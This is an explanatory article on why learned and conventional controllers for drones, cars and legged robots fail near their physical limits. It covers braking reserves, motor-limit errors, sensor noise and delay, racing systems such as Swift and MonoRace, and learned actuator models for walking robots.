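v = v₀ √(1 − a_real/a_plan)

The speed left at the target is proportional to the square root of the shortfall in braking force, so small shortfalls are surprisingly harmful. A force 10% below the plan leaves 32% of the original speed at the target, and a force 1% below it still leaves 10%. A drone braking from 10 metres per second with a 1% shortfall would stop only 5 centimetres past the target, but it would hit a wall at the target at 1 metre per second.

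If the controller had assumed a braking deceleration of 8 m/s², it would have started braking 6.25 metres before the target. The drone can actually brake at 9 m/s², so 1 m/s² would remain for corrections. With this reserve, the drone could start braking up to 0.07 seconds late and still stop at the target. It would finish only about 0.07 seconds later than under the most aggressive plan it could carry out. Software can also slow the reference when the motors saturate, but that would not stop the drone in time if it had already started braking too late.

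### Learning a command that jumps

Origer, De Wagter and colleagues (2023), in *Guidance & Control Networks for Time-Optimal Quadcopter Flight*, measured how well neural networks can learn such commands. They trained networks to imitate optimal flights of the Parrot Bebop, as Ferede and colleagues had done for energy-optimal flight, but with a cost that blends time and energy:

J = (1 − ε) T + ε ∫ ‖u‖² dt

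Here T is the flight time, and u holds the four motor commands, each from 0 (minimum rotor speed) to 1 (maximum). The solver minimises only energy when ε = 1 and only flight time when ε = 0. On one example flight, the energy-optimal solution took 1.65 seconds and the time-optimal one took 1.2 seconds.

The energy term smooths the commands. In Origer and colleagues' model, each command affects its rotor's acceleration linearly, so the optimal command for a motor with switching function s minimises ε u² + s u. This gives

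u = −s / (2ε), limited to between 0 and 1

With ε = 0.5, the command rises from 0 to 1 as s falls from 0 to −1. With ε = 0.05, it rises by the same amount while s falls by only 0.1, and with ε = 0 it jumps. A standard neural network is continuous, so it can only approximate a jump with a steep slope. Close to the switch, a small error in the measured state or in the network can produce nearly the opposite of the correct command.

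Origer and colleagues trained a network for each of 20 values of ε, using 10,000 optimal flights and the same amount of training each time. The error in the commands grew as the solutions approached minimum time:

| ε | Mean control error |
|---|---|
| 1 (energy-optimal) | 1.12% |
| 0.5 | 1.43% |
| 0.2 | 2.29% |
| 0.1 | 3.35% |
| 0 (time-optimal) | 8.37% |

These percentages are square roots of the mean squared error, which gives large mistakes extra weight. A network would score 8.37% if 99.3% of its commands were perfect and the other 0.7% were completely wrong, with a motor at minimum speed instead of maximum. So the average does not show how large the errors are around a switch.

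Origer and colleagues then flew each network in simulation, using the same equations and motor lag as the solver and no disturbances. Even so, the drone was hard to keep stable at ε = 0.1 and ε = 0. They suggest that a nearly time-optimal controller can tolerate a control error of at most about 3.35%.

This threshold is uncertain because lowering ε both increased the network's errors and reduced the control authority left to correct them, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Origer and colleagues expect more data, longer training or a larger network to reduce the errors, though a larger network would also run more slowly on the drone. They do not expect these changes to solve the problem completely, because even small errors are hard to recover from without spare motor power.

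### When the assumed motor limit is too high

A time-optimal controller also needs an accurate figure for its motors' maximum speed. Origer and colleagues had set the Bebop's maximum rotor speed at 12,000 rpm, but the real rotors reached only about 11,300 rpm. That limit fell by about 1 rpm every second as the battery drained, or about 360 rpm over a six-minute flight.

Origer and colleagues computed time-optimal landings from a hover at 5 metres, in which the drone descends and then brakes at full power until it touches the ground at rest. A drone with a limit of 12,000 rpm can start braking 0.1 seconds later than one with a limit of 10,000. At 10 metres per second, a delay of 0.1 seconds moves the braking point by 1 metre. A controller that overestimates the limit will therefore brake too late and crash. Measuring the rotor speeds in flight does not prevent this, because the shortfall appears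 only once the rotors should have reached full speed, when it is too late to avoid the crash.

Gravity makes the error worse in a landing because part of the thrust is needed to hold the drone up. Origer and colleagues put the Bebop's maximum thrust at about 1.7 times its weight, which leaves 0.7 times gravity, or 6.9 m/s², for braking a descent. If thrust falls by 10%, the maximum deceleration falls to 5.2 m/s², a loss of 24%.

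In another simulation, with ε = 0.4, they gave networks the wrong motor limit and compared the resulting flights with 10,000 optimal ones. The average position error was around 4 centimetres with the correct limit, and it grew as the assumed limit moved further above or below the real one. Underestimating the limit would be the safer mistake in the braking example, because it still leaves spare thrust.

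The real flights went better than this analysis suggests. Origer and colleagues capped the Bebop's rotors at 11,000 rpm and flew a network trained with ε = 0.5 around a 4-by-3-metre track, giving it a limit of 11,000, then 11,500, then 12,000 rpm. Because thrust grows with the square of rotor speed, the real maximum thrust was 8.5% lower than the given limit implied in the second case and 16% lower in the third. With larger overestimates, the drone strayed further from the optimal path during its start from hover and its first turn. But it kept flying even with the limit overstated by 1,000 rpm, and the later laps differed much less.

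Origer and colleagues write that they did not expect this, and conclude that a wrong motor limit is not the main cause of the gap between simulation and reality. Their evidence is three flights at a setting well short of time-optimal, where the energy term keeps the commands smooth and leaves some control authority. The drone also had room to drift wide in the first turn, whereas the ground leaves no such room in the landing. They think that a wrong limit could matter much more at ε = 0, which they did not fly.

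In other flights in the same study, Origer and colleagues moved the waypoints at random within one-metre squares. The drone missed them by a clearly larger distance at the faster setting of ε = 0.5 than with the energy-optimal network. Lowering ε further made the drone fly even faster, but its position errors grew and its flight became less stable.

### Finding the limit in flight

Origer and colleagues also developed an algorithm that corrects an overestimated limit during the flight:

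1. The onboard computer passes each motor command through the first-order lag model to predict the rotor's speed.
2. It subtracts the measured speed and adds up the difference over a short, recent time window.
3. If the total exceeds a threshold, the computer takes the highest speed measured in that window as the new limit.
4. The network receives this limit as an input and adjusts its commands.

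In a real flight that began with the limit estimated 700 rpm too high, the algorithm found the correct value 0.1 seconds after the first rotor saturated. The drone then strayed less from the optimal path than in flights where the overestimate was not corrected. In simulation, the algorithm also tracked a slowly falling limit to within 70 rpm.

The algorithm works only after a motor has reached its limit. On a racetrack, the hard acceleration at the start usually reveals the limit before the drone has to brake. In the landing, the motors first saturate during full-power braking, so the drone would already have lost the 0.1 seconds that matter. The algorithm also cannot detect an underestimated limit, because the motors never reach the real limit. It applies one limit to all four rotors, which holds back those that could turn faster.

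Training one network to handle many possible motor speed limits also had a drawback. Networks trained on limits from 10,500 to 13,000 rpm flew less consistent laps than those trained on limits from 11,000 to 12,000 rpm. Planning further ahead preserves some control authority with less of a drawback. In energy-optimal flights, a network that considered the next two waypoints saturated the motors less than one that considered only the next, probably because it braked and accelerated unnecessarily less often.

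### How racing controllers use the last of the thrust

In their 2023 comparison on the Bebop, Ferede and colleagues limited the policy that commanded the inner loop to a thrust of 15 m/s² and rotation rates of 3 radians per second, so that the inner loop had motor power left to use. They chose these limits by finding the fastest flight that remained stable. The thrust limit is about 1.5 times gravity, roughly a tenth below the maximum that Origer and colleagues give for this drone. Keeping this reserve slowed the drone only slightly on the racetrack. The policy that commanded the motors directly gained its advantage on the first lap, which includes the hard acceleration from hover, finishing in 3.22 seconds instead of 3.28. The two policies were about equally fast over the other five laps.

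Learned policies also tend to switch motor commands abruptly when their training rewards only speed. In *SkyDreamer*, Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues (2025) trained a racing policy that turns camera images into motor commands. In simulation, their policies often learned to switch the motors fully on and off, which on a real drone overheats the motors and can burn them out. The researchers added a penalty on the squared change between successive commands, which makes the policy switch more gently.

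Their drone also coped with a large loss of thrust. The policy estimates the maximum motor speed from in-flight observations. During one flight with a weak battery, the maximum fell from about 3,200 to 2,200 radians per second, well below the lowest value used in training. This drop of about 30% cut the maximum thrust by more than half. The drone changed its path and completed all five laps, including their vertical loops. This was a single flight, however, and the limit fell over several laps, which gave the policy time to adjust. A sudden loss while braking would be a harder test.

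*MonoRace* (2026) describes the system that won the Abu Dhabi autonomous racing competition in April 2025, beating three world-champion human pilots and the other AI teams. Its network commands the motors directly, 500 times a second, and can move a command from zero to full throttle in 2 milliseconds. The drone reached 28.23 metres per second on the competition track. Flying near the limits can succeed outside the laboratory, although winning races does not show how often a controller crashes or how much disturbance it can take.

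Sánchez Roncero and colleagues tested the value of extra authority more directly. The Crazyflie's standard software caps the total thrust that a policy can request at 0.73 newtons, and they raised this to 0.92, using more of what the motors could already deliver. They trained policies with the standard cap, with the higher cap, and with the higher cap plus a measurement of battery voltage. Each policy had to follow a circle of 1 metre radius. For a drone of mass m at speed v on a circle of radius r, the thrust needed before drag and attitude corrections is

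T = m √(g² + (v²/r)²)

At 3.36 metres per second this is 0.57 newtons, and all the policies had a mean error of about 4 centimetres. At 3.84 metres per second it is 0.67 newtons, which leaves little reserve under the standard cap. The error of the policy with that cap rose to 14.3 centimetres, compared with 8.5 for the higher cap and 7.2 for the higher cap with a voltage measurement. The higher cap also shortened a 20-lap race from 106.2 seconds to 99.8, and adding the voltage measurement shortened it to 95.2. No drone crashed in any of the 27 races.

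The result changed at 4.08 metres per second, where flying the circle takes 0.73 newtons of thrust, all that the standard cap allows. The policy with the higher cap should have had 25% in reserve, but without the voltage measurement it tracked the circle worse than the policy with the standard cap. The motors saturated more often on the real drone than in simulation. Sánchez Roncero and colleagues don't know exactly why, but list errors in the state estimate and unmodelled turning forces as possible causes. Raising the cap on requested thrust therefore doesn't guarantee more control authority, because the motors must also correct the drone's attitude and they deliver less thrust as the battery's voltage drops. The policy with the voltage measurement still tracked best at this speed. The researchers flew only one trained policy of each kind, five or six times at each speed, so some of these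 differences may be particular to those policies.

### Failed stunts and hard driving

Tyres have a similar shared limit. The combined force of a tyre along and across its direction of travel cannot exceed the friction coefficient μ times the load on it:

√(F_x² + F_y²) ≤ μ F_z

A tyre that uses all its grip for braking has none left for steering. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi, 2026) tests a learned controller at this limit in a J-turn, in which a car drives backwards at speed, spins through 180 degrees and continues forwards. The controller sets fixed commands for five phases and the conditions for switching between them, rather than computing a new command at every moment. The controller cannot undo a switch that comes too early or too late.

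The controller's developers had reported success in 90% of trials, all on dry asphalt from the same starting condition. Chandra Shekar and colleagues simulated 1,152 trials, one for each combination of four kinds of weather, day or night, four waiting times before the start, four reverse speeds and three headings at which the main switches occurred, and three lengths of driving afterwards. A trial passed if the car turned to within 10 degrees of a full reversal and had almost stopped rotating and sliding by the end. Only 195 trials, or 16.9%, passed.

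Rejected trials were more aggressive than accepted ones. Their peak sideways acceleration averaged 21.4 m/s², compared with 17.0, and their peak turning rate averaged 181 degrees per second, compared with 150. This fits the idea that a controller is more likely to fail closer to its limits, but the correlation does not show that aggressive driving caused the failures.

The trials differed in several ways that could affect both acceleration and success. All those that started half a second after the simulator placed the car on the road failed, most likely because the car was still settling on its suspension. Reverse speed also mattered, but the pass rate did not fall steadily as speed rose. At 6 metres per second, the gentlest setting, trials passed with only one of the three headings for the switch. At 10 metres per second, between 38 and 56% passed, depending on the heading, and at 14 or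 more almost none did. Losing control could also cause a higher peak acceleration, since a car that has already lost control may spin faster. The rejected group included different kinds of failure, with 271 cars turning too far and 299 turning less than 30 degrees.

The simulated accelerations are not physically possible. At the highest friction tested, μ = 0.9, tyres can produce a sideways acceleration of about 8.8 m/s², around half the average peak in the accepted trials. Chandra Shekar and colleagues found this problem when they compared the simulator with a real car, and suspect that the simulated suspension is too stiff. The real car made two J-turns at about 6 m/s, with peaks of 1.55 and 4.88 m/s². Both succeeded, so there is no failed real-car run for comparison.

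Much of the fall from 90 to 16.9% reflects how sensitive the manoeuvre is to the timing of its switches, rather than how the tuned controller would cope with rain or a different start. The tests changed the switching speeds and headings that the controller's developers had tuned, as well as the weather and the starting condition. Six of the twelve combinations of speed and heading never produced an accepted trial.

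## What do sensor noise, estimation error and delay add?

A controller with an accurate model and spare motor power can still fail if its state estimate is wrong. Laboratory drones often avoid this problem because a motion-capture system uses cameras around the hall to track their position precisely. *MonoRace* points out that earlier networks that, like its own, command the motors directly relied on such a system. Without one, a robot has to estimate its state from its own sensors.

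An estimate x̂ can differ from the true state x in three ways:

x̂(t) = x(t − T) + b(t) + n(t)

The noise n changes at random from one reading to the next and averages out over time. The bias b is an error that stays constant or drifts slowly. The delay T is the time before a change in the robot's motion affects its commands.

### Noise and bias in the loop

Feedback multiplies noise by its gains. Suppose the simple controller with K_p = 10 and K_d = 6 receives position readings with random errors of about 1 centimetre. Through K_p, this noise changes the commanded acceleration by only 0.1 m/s². But K_d acts on velocity, and if the software computes velocity from two readings 0.01 seconds apart, their errors combine to about 1.4 centimetres. The resulting velocity error is 1.4 m/s, which produces a command error of 8.5 m/s², almost as large as gravitational acceleration. The drone barely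 moves in response, as with other rapidly changing disturbances, but the motors get a different command with every reading. Constantly speeding up and slowing down wastes power and heats the motors.

Filtering reduces the jitter but adds delay. The average of the last nine readings has a third of the noise, but it describes where the robot was four readings earlier, which is 40 milliseconds at 100 readings a second. A Kalman filter adds less delay because it predicts the robot's motion between readings, but its predictions depend on a model or on other sensors, which also have errors.

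A filter does not remove bias. If the position estimate is wrong by a constant b, feedback acts on e + b instead of e:

ë + K_d ė + K_p (e + b) = 0

The robot settles at e = −b, so an estimate that is 10 centimetres too high leaves the drone 10 centimetres too low. Higher gains do not correct this offset. Neither does an integral term, because it adds up the estimated error, which is already zero.

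A bias in the estimated tilt acts more like a model error. It leaves the thrust pointing slightly sideways, as an off-centre payload can, and the drone settles to one side of its reference position. An integral term can remove this offset if the position measurement is correct. On a walking robot, an error in the estimated tilt can cause a fall.

Bias does the most damage when the robot cannot measure its position and has to calculate it from acceleration. An accelerometer bias of 0.1 m/s² produces a position error of 5 centimetres after one second and 5 metres after ten. Racing drones therefore need a camera to correct their position estimates.

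### How delay causes overshoot

A delay makes the controller correct an error that has since changed. When the robot reaches its target, the latest measurement still shows it short of the target, so the controller keeps pushing.

Engineers describe this effect by following an oscillation once around the loop, from the measured error through the controller and the robot and back to the measurement. At the crossover frequency ω_c, the oscillation returns at its original size. If it also returns half a cycle late, each correction sustains the oscillation instead of damping it. The phase margin is the additional lag, in degrees, that the loop can take at ω_c before this happens.

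A delay of T seconds adds a lag of ω_c T radians. For a crossover frequency of 10 radians per second and a delay of 40 milliseconds, this is

10 × 0.04 = 0.4 radians ≈ 23 degrees

A loop that had a phase margin of 65 degrees now has 42.

To convert this margin into overshoot, engineers often treat the loop as a second-order system, which behaves like a mass on a damped spring. Its damping ratio ζ is roughly the phase margin in degrees divided by 100. After a sudden change of target, the system overshoots by the following fraction of the change:

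overshoot = exp(−πζ / √(1 − ζ²))

The overshoot is about 7% with ζ = 0.65 and about 23% with ζ = 0.42. A drone moving to a target 1 metre away would go about 23 centimetres too far instead of 7.

These figures are approximate. The exact relation between margin and damping in a second-order system gives 5% and 27%. A loop with a delay is not second-order, and real loops also contain motor lag and filters. The calculation also assumes movements small enough not to saturate the motors. A trained network has no single crossover frequency, because its effective gains change with the robot's state.

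A long enough delay makes the loop unstable. The original margin of 65 degrees is 1.13 radians, so a delay of 113 milliseconds uses all of it. With any longer delay, each swing is larger than the last until the motors saturate or the robot crashes.

Delay also limits how far engineers can raise the gains to reduce the effect of model errors. If we ignore motor lag, the controller with K_p = 10 and K_d = 6 has a crossover frequency of 6.2 radians per second and a phase margin of 75 degrees, so it tolerates a delay of up to 0.21 seconds. To cut the steady error from a model mismatch to a quarter with the same damping, engineers have to raise K_p to 40 and K_d to 12. This doubles the crossover frequency and halves the tolerable delay to 0.105 seconds.

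If the delay is known, software can compensate for much of it by predicting the present state from old measurements. *On Your Own* (Bosello, Pinzarrone and colleagues, 2025) describes a racing drone with a model predictive controller. The software uses the drone's recent commands and a simple model of its motion to predict the state the drone will have reached after computation, communication and motor delays. The paper describes this step as crucial for following the planned path.

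The *MonoRace* drone records when it took each image. It uses the image to correct its estimate for that moment, then applies the accelerometer and gyroscope readings that have arrived since. In a simulation of the competition track, with images delayed by 17 milliseconds, this method had a typical position error of 0.103 metres, compared with 0.289 metres when the software treated each image as current. A drone flying at 17 metres per second travels about 0.289 metres in 17 milliseconds, so the delay alone could explain the larger error.

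### Why trained networks amplify noise

For small changes, a network multiplies an error in its input by the slope of its output:

Δu ≈ −K Δx̂

K is the matrix of effective gains described earlier. If a network's motor command goes from zero to full power over a small change in the estimated state, noise of that size can switch the motor fully on and off. If the training simulator has no noise and its motors cannot overheat, this jitter may not reduce the policy's reward.

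Steep slopes can develop even in simple tasks. In *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020) trained networks to move a point along a line to a target. There was no noise, and the best command was the remaining distance. The networks instead learned to take a large step in one direction or the other, almost like a switch. Such a policy cannot stop at the target. If every step has length 1 and the point is 0.1 short, it jumps to 0.9 beyond the target, then back to 0.1 short, and keeps alternating between the two.

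Their method, Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness (CAPS), subtracts two penalties from the training objective J:

J_CAPS = J − λ_T ‖π(s_t) − π(s_{t+1})‖ − λ_S ‖π(s_t) − π(s̄_t)‖

The first penalty grows with the change in command between consecutive time steps. The second grows with the difference between the commands for the current state s_t and a randomly disturbed copy of it, s̄_t, so it directly penalises commands that change steeply with the state. The weights λ_T and λ_S set the strengths of the two penalties.

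Mysore and colleagues tested CAPS on a real quadrotor, using a network that turned a pilot's desired rotation rates into motor commands. They compared it with a conventional proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller and with Neuroflight, an earlier learned controller trained with an elaborate reward meant to make it smooth. The smoothness score in the table rises with the strength and frequency of oscillations in the motor commands, so lower is better.

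| Controller | Tracking error (deg/s) | Current (amps) | Smoothness score (×1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 5.0 | 8.1 | 0.40 |
| Neuroflight | 5.2 | 22.9 | 4.30 |
| Network, first penalty only | 7.8 | 7.6 | 1.10 |
| Network, second penalty only | 14.9 | 4.6 | 0.37 |
| Network, both penalties (CAPS) | 9.3 | 4.9 | 0.16 |

CAPS cut the current by 79% compared with Neuroflight, but its tracking error was almost twice that of either Neuroflight or the PID controller. A policy that changes its commands gradually also corrects errors more slowly. However, all ten networks trained with CAPS could fly the drone, while only a few of those trained with Neuroflight's method could. The Neuroflight row in the table shows the best of its networks.

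Filtering the output of a trained network is a simpler remedy, but it can make control worse because the filter adds lag that was absent in training. When Mysore and colleagues added filters to a well-trained network in the point-on-a-line task, two filters caused slight overshoot and oscillation, and a third caused complete loss of control. The same filters had worked with a PID controller. Mysore and colleagues also observed that networks tend to learn jerkier behaviour when they issue commands much faster than the robot can respond.

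CAPS penalises changes in the command but not its size. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for the Low-Level Control of a Quadrotor UAV* (2023) therefore also discourages commands far from a nominal one, the thrust each rotor needs to hover. This saves power and avoids abrupt changes in heading.

Recent racing policies use simpler penalties of the same kind, such as the one on squared command changes in *SkyDreamer*. Of the six networks that the MonoRace team trained for the 2025 competition, only the two fastest had a penalty on changes in the motor commands. Such a penalty therefore doesn't rule out very fast flight, but the networks differed in many other settings, so their lap times don't show what the penalty contributed.

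### Swift: training on measured errors

Another approach is to train a policy on the estimation errors expected in use. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) applies this to Swift, a drone that raced human champions using only its onboard sensors. Swift estimates its motion by visual-inertial odometry, which combines camera images with accelerometer and gyroscope readings. At high speed, motion blur makes this estimate drift. A neural network finds the racing gates in the images, and a Kalman filter uses their known positions to correct the drift. The policy turns the corrected estimate into thrust and body rates.

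Kaufmann and colleagues measured and reproduced the remaining errors as follows:

1. They trained a first policy in an idealised simulator.
2. They flew it on the real track for about 50 seconds in total, with a motion-capture system supplying the state estimate. At the same time, they recorded the estimate from the onboard sensors.
3. They fitted a residual model of perception to the differences between the two. For this they used Gaussian processes, a statistical method that can generate new random error curves resembling the recorded ones.
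4. They fitted a residual model of the dynamics, which predicts the missing acceleration from the five most similar moments in the recorded flights.
5. They added both models to the simulator and continued training.

The error curves matter because a drifting estimate stays wrong for some time. Independent noise at every time step would average out much sooner, so it would not prepare the policy for a lasting offset.

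Kaufmann and colleagues then tested Swift in simulation against three alternatives: a policy trained only in the idealised simulator, a policy trained with domain randomisation, and a model predictive controller following a precomputed time-optimal path. With simple dynamics and a perfect state estimate, all four completed the track, and the model predictive controller had the fastest lap. When the researchers added realistic estimation errors, aerodynamics or both, none of the alternatives completed a lap, while Swift completed the track in every case with slightly longer lap times.

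They found methods with precomputed paths particularly sensitive to such errors. This fits the earlier examples, in which a time-optimal reference left no thrust for corrections. But the two alternative policies had no planned path and also failed, so removing the path isn't enough to prevent failure.

The comparison also favours Swift, because the simulated estimation errors came from the same model that Swift had trained on. Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not entirely fair, and they repeated part of it after giving the alternatives the same error model. The alternatives all got further around the track, but only Swift finished reliably. Even the repeated comparison tested the controllers on familiar errors, not on a new track or with a damaged sensor.

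In real races, Swift won 15 of 25 against three human champions. It lost four by hitting a gate, four by colliding with its opponent and two by being slower. A wrong estimate, a model error or a risky line can cause a gate collision, and the race results don't show which caused these four. Swift always flew for the fastest expected time, so it took risks even when it was ahead, whereas the human pilots could slow down to protect a lead.

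Swift's latency from sensing to command was 40 milliseconds, the same as in the phase-margin example, while expert pilots average about 220. The simple loop in that example would be unstable with a 220-millisecond delay, so human pilots probably compensate by anticipating. They also cope better than Swift with changes in lighting. Swift's gate detector relied on the track looking as it had in training, and Kaufmann and colleagues warn that the system can fail if the track looks different.

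### Flying beyond the images used in training

In *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control*, Dean and Recht (2020) simulated the loss of a drone whose learned perception no longer recognised the ground below. The drone flew at a height of 40 metres with a camera pointing straight down. The controller had an exact model of the drone's motion, so any error had to come from perception. To estimate the drone's position, the software compared the current image with about 2,000 training images and took a weighted average of the positions where the most similar ones had been recorded.

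The training images came from circular flights with radii between about 35 and 45 metres. The drone followed an elliptical route well when its half-widths were 38 and 40 metres. Dean and Recht then reduced the smaller half-width to 32 metres, so part of the route lay about 3 metres inside the innermost training circle. The estimation error grew there, and the drone left the region covered by the images and became unstable. The software briefly recovered a usable estimate, but the drone did not return to its route.

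When no training image is similar enough, this kind of estimator outputs zero, the centre of the map. The estimate then stays the same wherever the drone goes, so feedback can no longer correct its motion. Each error makes the next one more likely, as with a learned policy outside its training data, though here the estimator is at fault.

In a second simulation, a car drifted off its route and lost control even though its training images covered the area it drove through. The images covered too few of the directions in which the car could face. The car completed the same route with a conventional mapping method, which adds new images to its map as the car drives.

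A small average error therefore doesn't guarantee safety. Dean and Recht construct an example in which the estimate is perfect throughout a known region except at a single point. The average error is zero, but a reference that leads the robot through that point makes an unstable system run away. A guarantee has to limit the error at every point, which takes much more data. In their analysis, the bound on the extra tracking cost shrinks with the number of training samples N roughly as

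N^(−1/(p+4))

where p is the number of position coordinates that affect the image. For p = 2, halving the bound takes 64 times as much data, and for p = 3 it takes 128 times as much. These are worst-case guarantees for one kind of estimator, and practical systems often do better.

### Onboard vision in races since 2025

Swift's developers needed motion capture to measure its estimation errors. The organisers of the April 2025 competition in Abu Dhabi banned external tracking, even during practice, and allowed each drone only one camera and its inertial sensors.

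*Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) describes another team's entry. The drone reached 43 kilometres per hour in the main time trial, less than half the MonoRace drone's top speed, and over 59 on the straight drag-race track. It still finished on the podium in several events.

Bosello and colleagues also raced a drone without external tracking, outside that competition. They planned its path for a maximum thrust of 3.8 times the drone's weight, although its motors could deliver about 7 times with a full battery. The drone's best lap took 5.60 seconds, compared with 5.04 for the human pilot, who won the head-to-head race, although Bosello and colleagues write that their drone can match professional pilots.

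*MonoRace* gives the most detailed account of what goes wrong in flight. One source of bias was the camera's flexible mount, which shifted after impacts and repairs. If the camera's angle is wrong by 2 degrees, a gate 5 metres away appears 17 centimetres from its true position, and the gate openings were only 1.5 metres wide. The team had no external measurements, so they flew a lap with one of their safer networks and compared where the gates appeared in the images with where the state estimate placed them. An optimisation program then searched for the camera angles that made the two match best. In ten simulated flights with misalignments of up to 2 degrees, it reduced the average error to 0.14 degrees in pitch, 0.49 in roll and 0.71 in yaw.

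A more dangerous problem came from the accelerometer, which could measure up to 16 times gravity. The drone's thrust reached 7 times gravity, and vibration pushed the readings past the limit in sharp turns. The readings then became erratic, the Kalman filter calculated a wrong position from them, and several drones crashed. The team added a check that compares the measured acceleration with a drone model's prediction. If the two differ by more than 22 m/s², the filter uses the prediction and gives more weight to the camera.

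The network that won the time trial completed two of four flights without this correction and all three flights with it. Seven flights are too few for a reliable success rate, but when the team replayed the recording of a crash, the corrected filter also showed the drone heading for the gate that it hit. The check misses errors below its threshold. An error just under the threshold would still change the velocity estimate by about 2 metres per second if it lasted a tenth of a second.

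Electrical interference also corrupted between 8 and 75% of the images in ten recorded flights. One drone crashed when its camera failed completely. Another, with 75% of its images corrupted, flew more than 25 metres without a usable image, passed through one gate and hit the next. But a drone with half of its images corrupted completed the track. The software rejects position measurements that are too far from its current estimate and relies on the inertial sensors until a good image arrives. This rule could also reject a correct measurement after the estimate has drifted, so the software accepts larger differences as its estimate becomes less certain.

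In the team's simulator, about 90% of flights succeeded when each network flew 100 times with all the model's parameters varied by up to 30%. The simulated lap times closely matched the real ones, but the simulated crash rates were less reliable because the simulator did not accurately model errors in vision-based state estimation. *MonoRace* also lists as a limitation that the policies learned to fly as if their state estimate were perfect, and suggests training vision and control together as a possible solution.

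## Why do walking robots that pass their tests still fall?

Unlike a quadrotor, which always has air to push against, a walking robot can push only on the ground, through whichever feet are touching it. Those feet land and lift off several times a second, so the forces available to the controller can change completely within a few hundredths of a second. Learned policies have still walked through mud, rubble and stairwells without falling, but researchers have made one of the most reliable lose its balance on flat ground using only small disturbances.

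### What a slip or a missed step changes

In simplified form, a legged robot moves according to

M q̈ + h = τ + Σ Jᵢᵀ fᵢ

The vector q describes the position of the body and joints, M contains the masses and moments of inertia, and h contains the effects of gravity and speed. The torques τ act only on the joints, since no motor pushes the body directly. The ground exerts the force fᵢ on foot i, and Jᵢ converts that force into its effect on the body and joints.

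Each fᵢ is zero while its foot is in the air. A foot on the ground can push but not pull, and its grip has the same limit as a tyre's, so the horizontal force cannot exceed μ times the vertical load. On level ground, friction can accelerate the body horizontally at no more than μg, which is 5.9 m/s² for μ = 0.6 and 2.0 m/s² for μ = 0.2. A command that is safe on dry concrete can make the feet slide on wet metal one step later.

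Many model errors in flight change gradually, as the drone speeds up or its battery drains. In walking, a slip removes part of the expected force from the ground at once, and a missed step delays that force. If a robot steps down onto ground 5 centimetres lower than expected, and no other foot is supporting it, it falls freely for 0.1 seconds and lands at about 1 metre per second.

Errors in balance also grow quickly. A trotting robot stands on two diagonally opposite feet while the other two swing forward, so its body balances on a line like an upside-down pendulum. Let x be the horizontal distance of the centre of mass from that line, and H its height above the ground. Then

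ẍ = (g / H) x

If a robot's body is 0.6 metres above the ground and starts at rest 1 centimetre off the line, it will be 2.6 centimetres off after 0.4 seconds, roughly the time a leg takes to swing forward. If a push gives the body a sideways speed of 0.2 metres per second, it will move 12 centimetres in that time. A drone drifting at a steady 0.2 metres per second would move 8 centimetres.

The robot recovers by placing its next feet further out, which works only if those feet stay where they land. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey of ways to attack these robots, identifies the same two weak moments: while a leg is swinging, when the area of support is smallest, and just after it lands, when the new foot may slip.

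### A learned model of the joints

Joints are another source of model error. Many simulators assume that a joint instantly produces whatever torque its proportional-derivative loop computes. Real joints have friction, delays in software and electronics, and limits on torque and speed. ANYmal, a four-legged robot, also has a spring between each motor and its joint. The spring helps the joint withstand impacts, but it also makes the joint's response time depend on the size of the movement.

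Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, replaced the joint equations with a small neural network and kept ordinary physics for the rest of the robot. The network estimates the torque from the joint's recent history:

τ̂(t) = f( e(t), e(t − 0.01), e(t − 0.02), q̇(t), q̇(t − 0.01), q̇(t − 0.02) )

Here e is the difference between the target and actual joint angles, q̇ is the joint's speed, and times are in seconds. The network needs this history because the robot cannot measure some of the actuator's internal state, such as the speed of the motor behind the spring.

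To collect training data, Hwangbo and colleagues moved the robot's feet up and down in waves of 5 to 10 centimetres, at 1 to 25 cycles per second, while pushing the robot by hand. All twelve joints have the same type of actuator, so less than four minutes of recording at 400 readings a second gave them more than a million samples. Networks trained on a narrower range of frequencies made the simulated robot oscillate unnaturally.

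The network's average torque error was 0.74 newton-metres on recordings kept out of training, compared with 3.55 for a model of an ideal actuator without delay. Both errors were larger when trained policies controlled the robot's walking, at 0.97 and 5.74 newton-metres. For scale, the learned walking controller used about 8 newton-metres per joint on average in one test.

Hwangbo and colleagues then trained policies in the same way with three different joint models: the network, the ideal actuator, and a set of equations they had tuned for more than a week. The real robot's legs shook violently and it fell before completing a single step when it ran a policy trained with the ideal actuator or the equations. When it ran the policy trained with the network, it walked for five minutes without falling while people pushed it.

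Hwangbo and colleagues attribute the shaking mainly to delays that the other two models did not represent properly. Late corrections can reinforce an oscillation, as in the phase-margin calculation for drones.

The network also let the policy use nearly all of the robot's strength. A second policy, trained for speed, ran at 1.58 metres per second in simulation and 1.5 on the real robot. It reached the joints' limits of 40 newton-metres of torque and 12 radians per second of speed. The policies kept working for more than three months, during which the team added about 2 kilograms of equipment and replaced one drive with one that had a spring three times stiffer.

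### From quadruped joints to humanoid ankles

Hwangbo and colleagues could train their network because ANYmal measures the torque at each joint, which many robots do not. In *ASAP*, Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025) developed a correction that needs only recorded motion and tested it on the Unitree G1 humanoid. They first trained policies in simulation to imitate human movements, but these policies performed worse on the real robot.

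The correction is a residual model that changes the simulator's commands instead of its physics:

1. The researchers run the policies on the real robot and record its movements with motion capture.
2. They start the simulator from a recorded state and give it the recorded command a. The simulated robot usually ends up somewhere slightly different.
3. A network learns an adjustment Δa that makes the simulated result match the recorded one.
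4. They fix this network inside the simulator and continue training the policies there.
5. The retrained policies run on the real robot without the correction.

If the real motors are weaker than the simulated ones, the network learns to weaken the leg commands in the simulator. The policy then has to learn a jump that weaker motors can perform.

Fast movements during data collection overheated the joint motors, and two robots broke. Correcting all 23 joints would have taken more than 400 recorded clips, so Gao and colleagues corrected only the four ankle joints, for which 100 clips were enough. The G1 moves its ankles through a mechanical linkage that ordinary simulators represent poorly.

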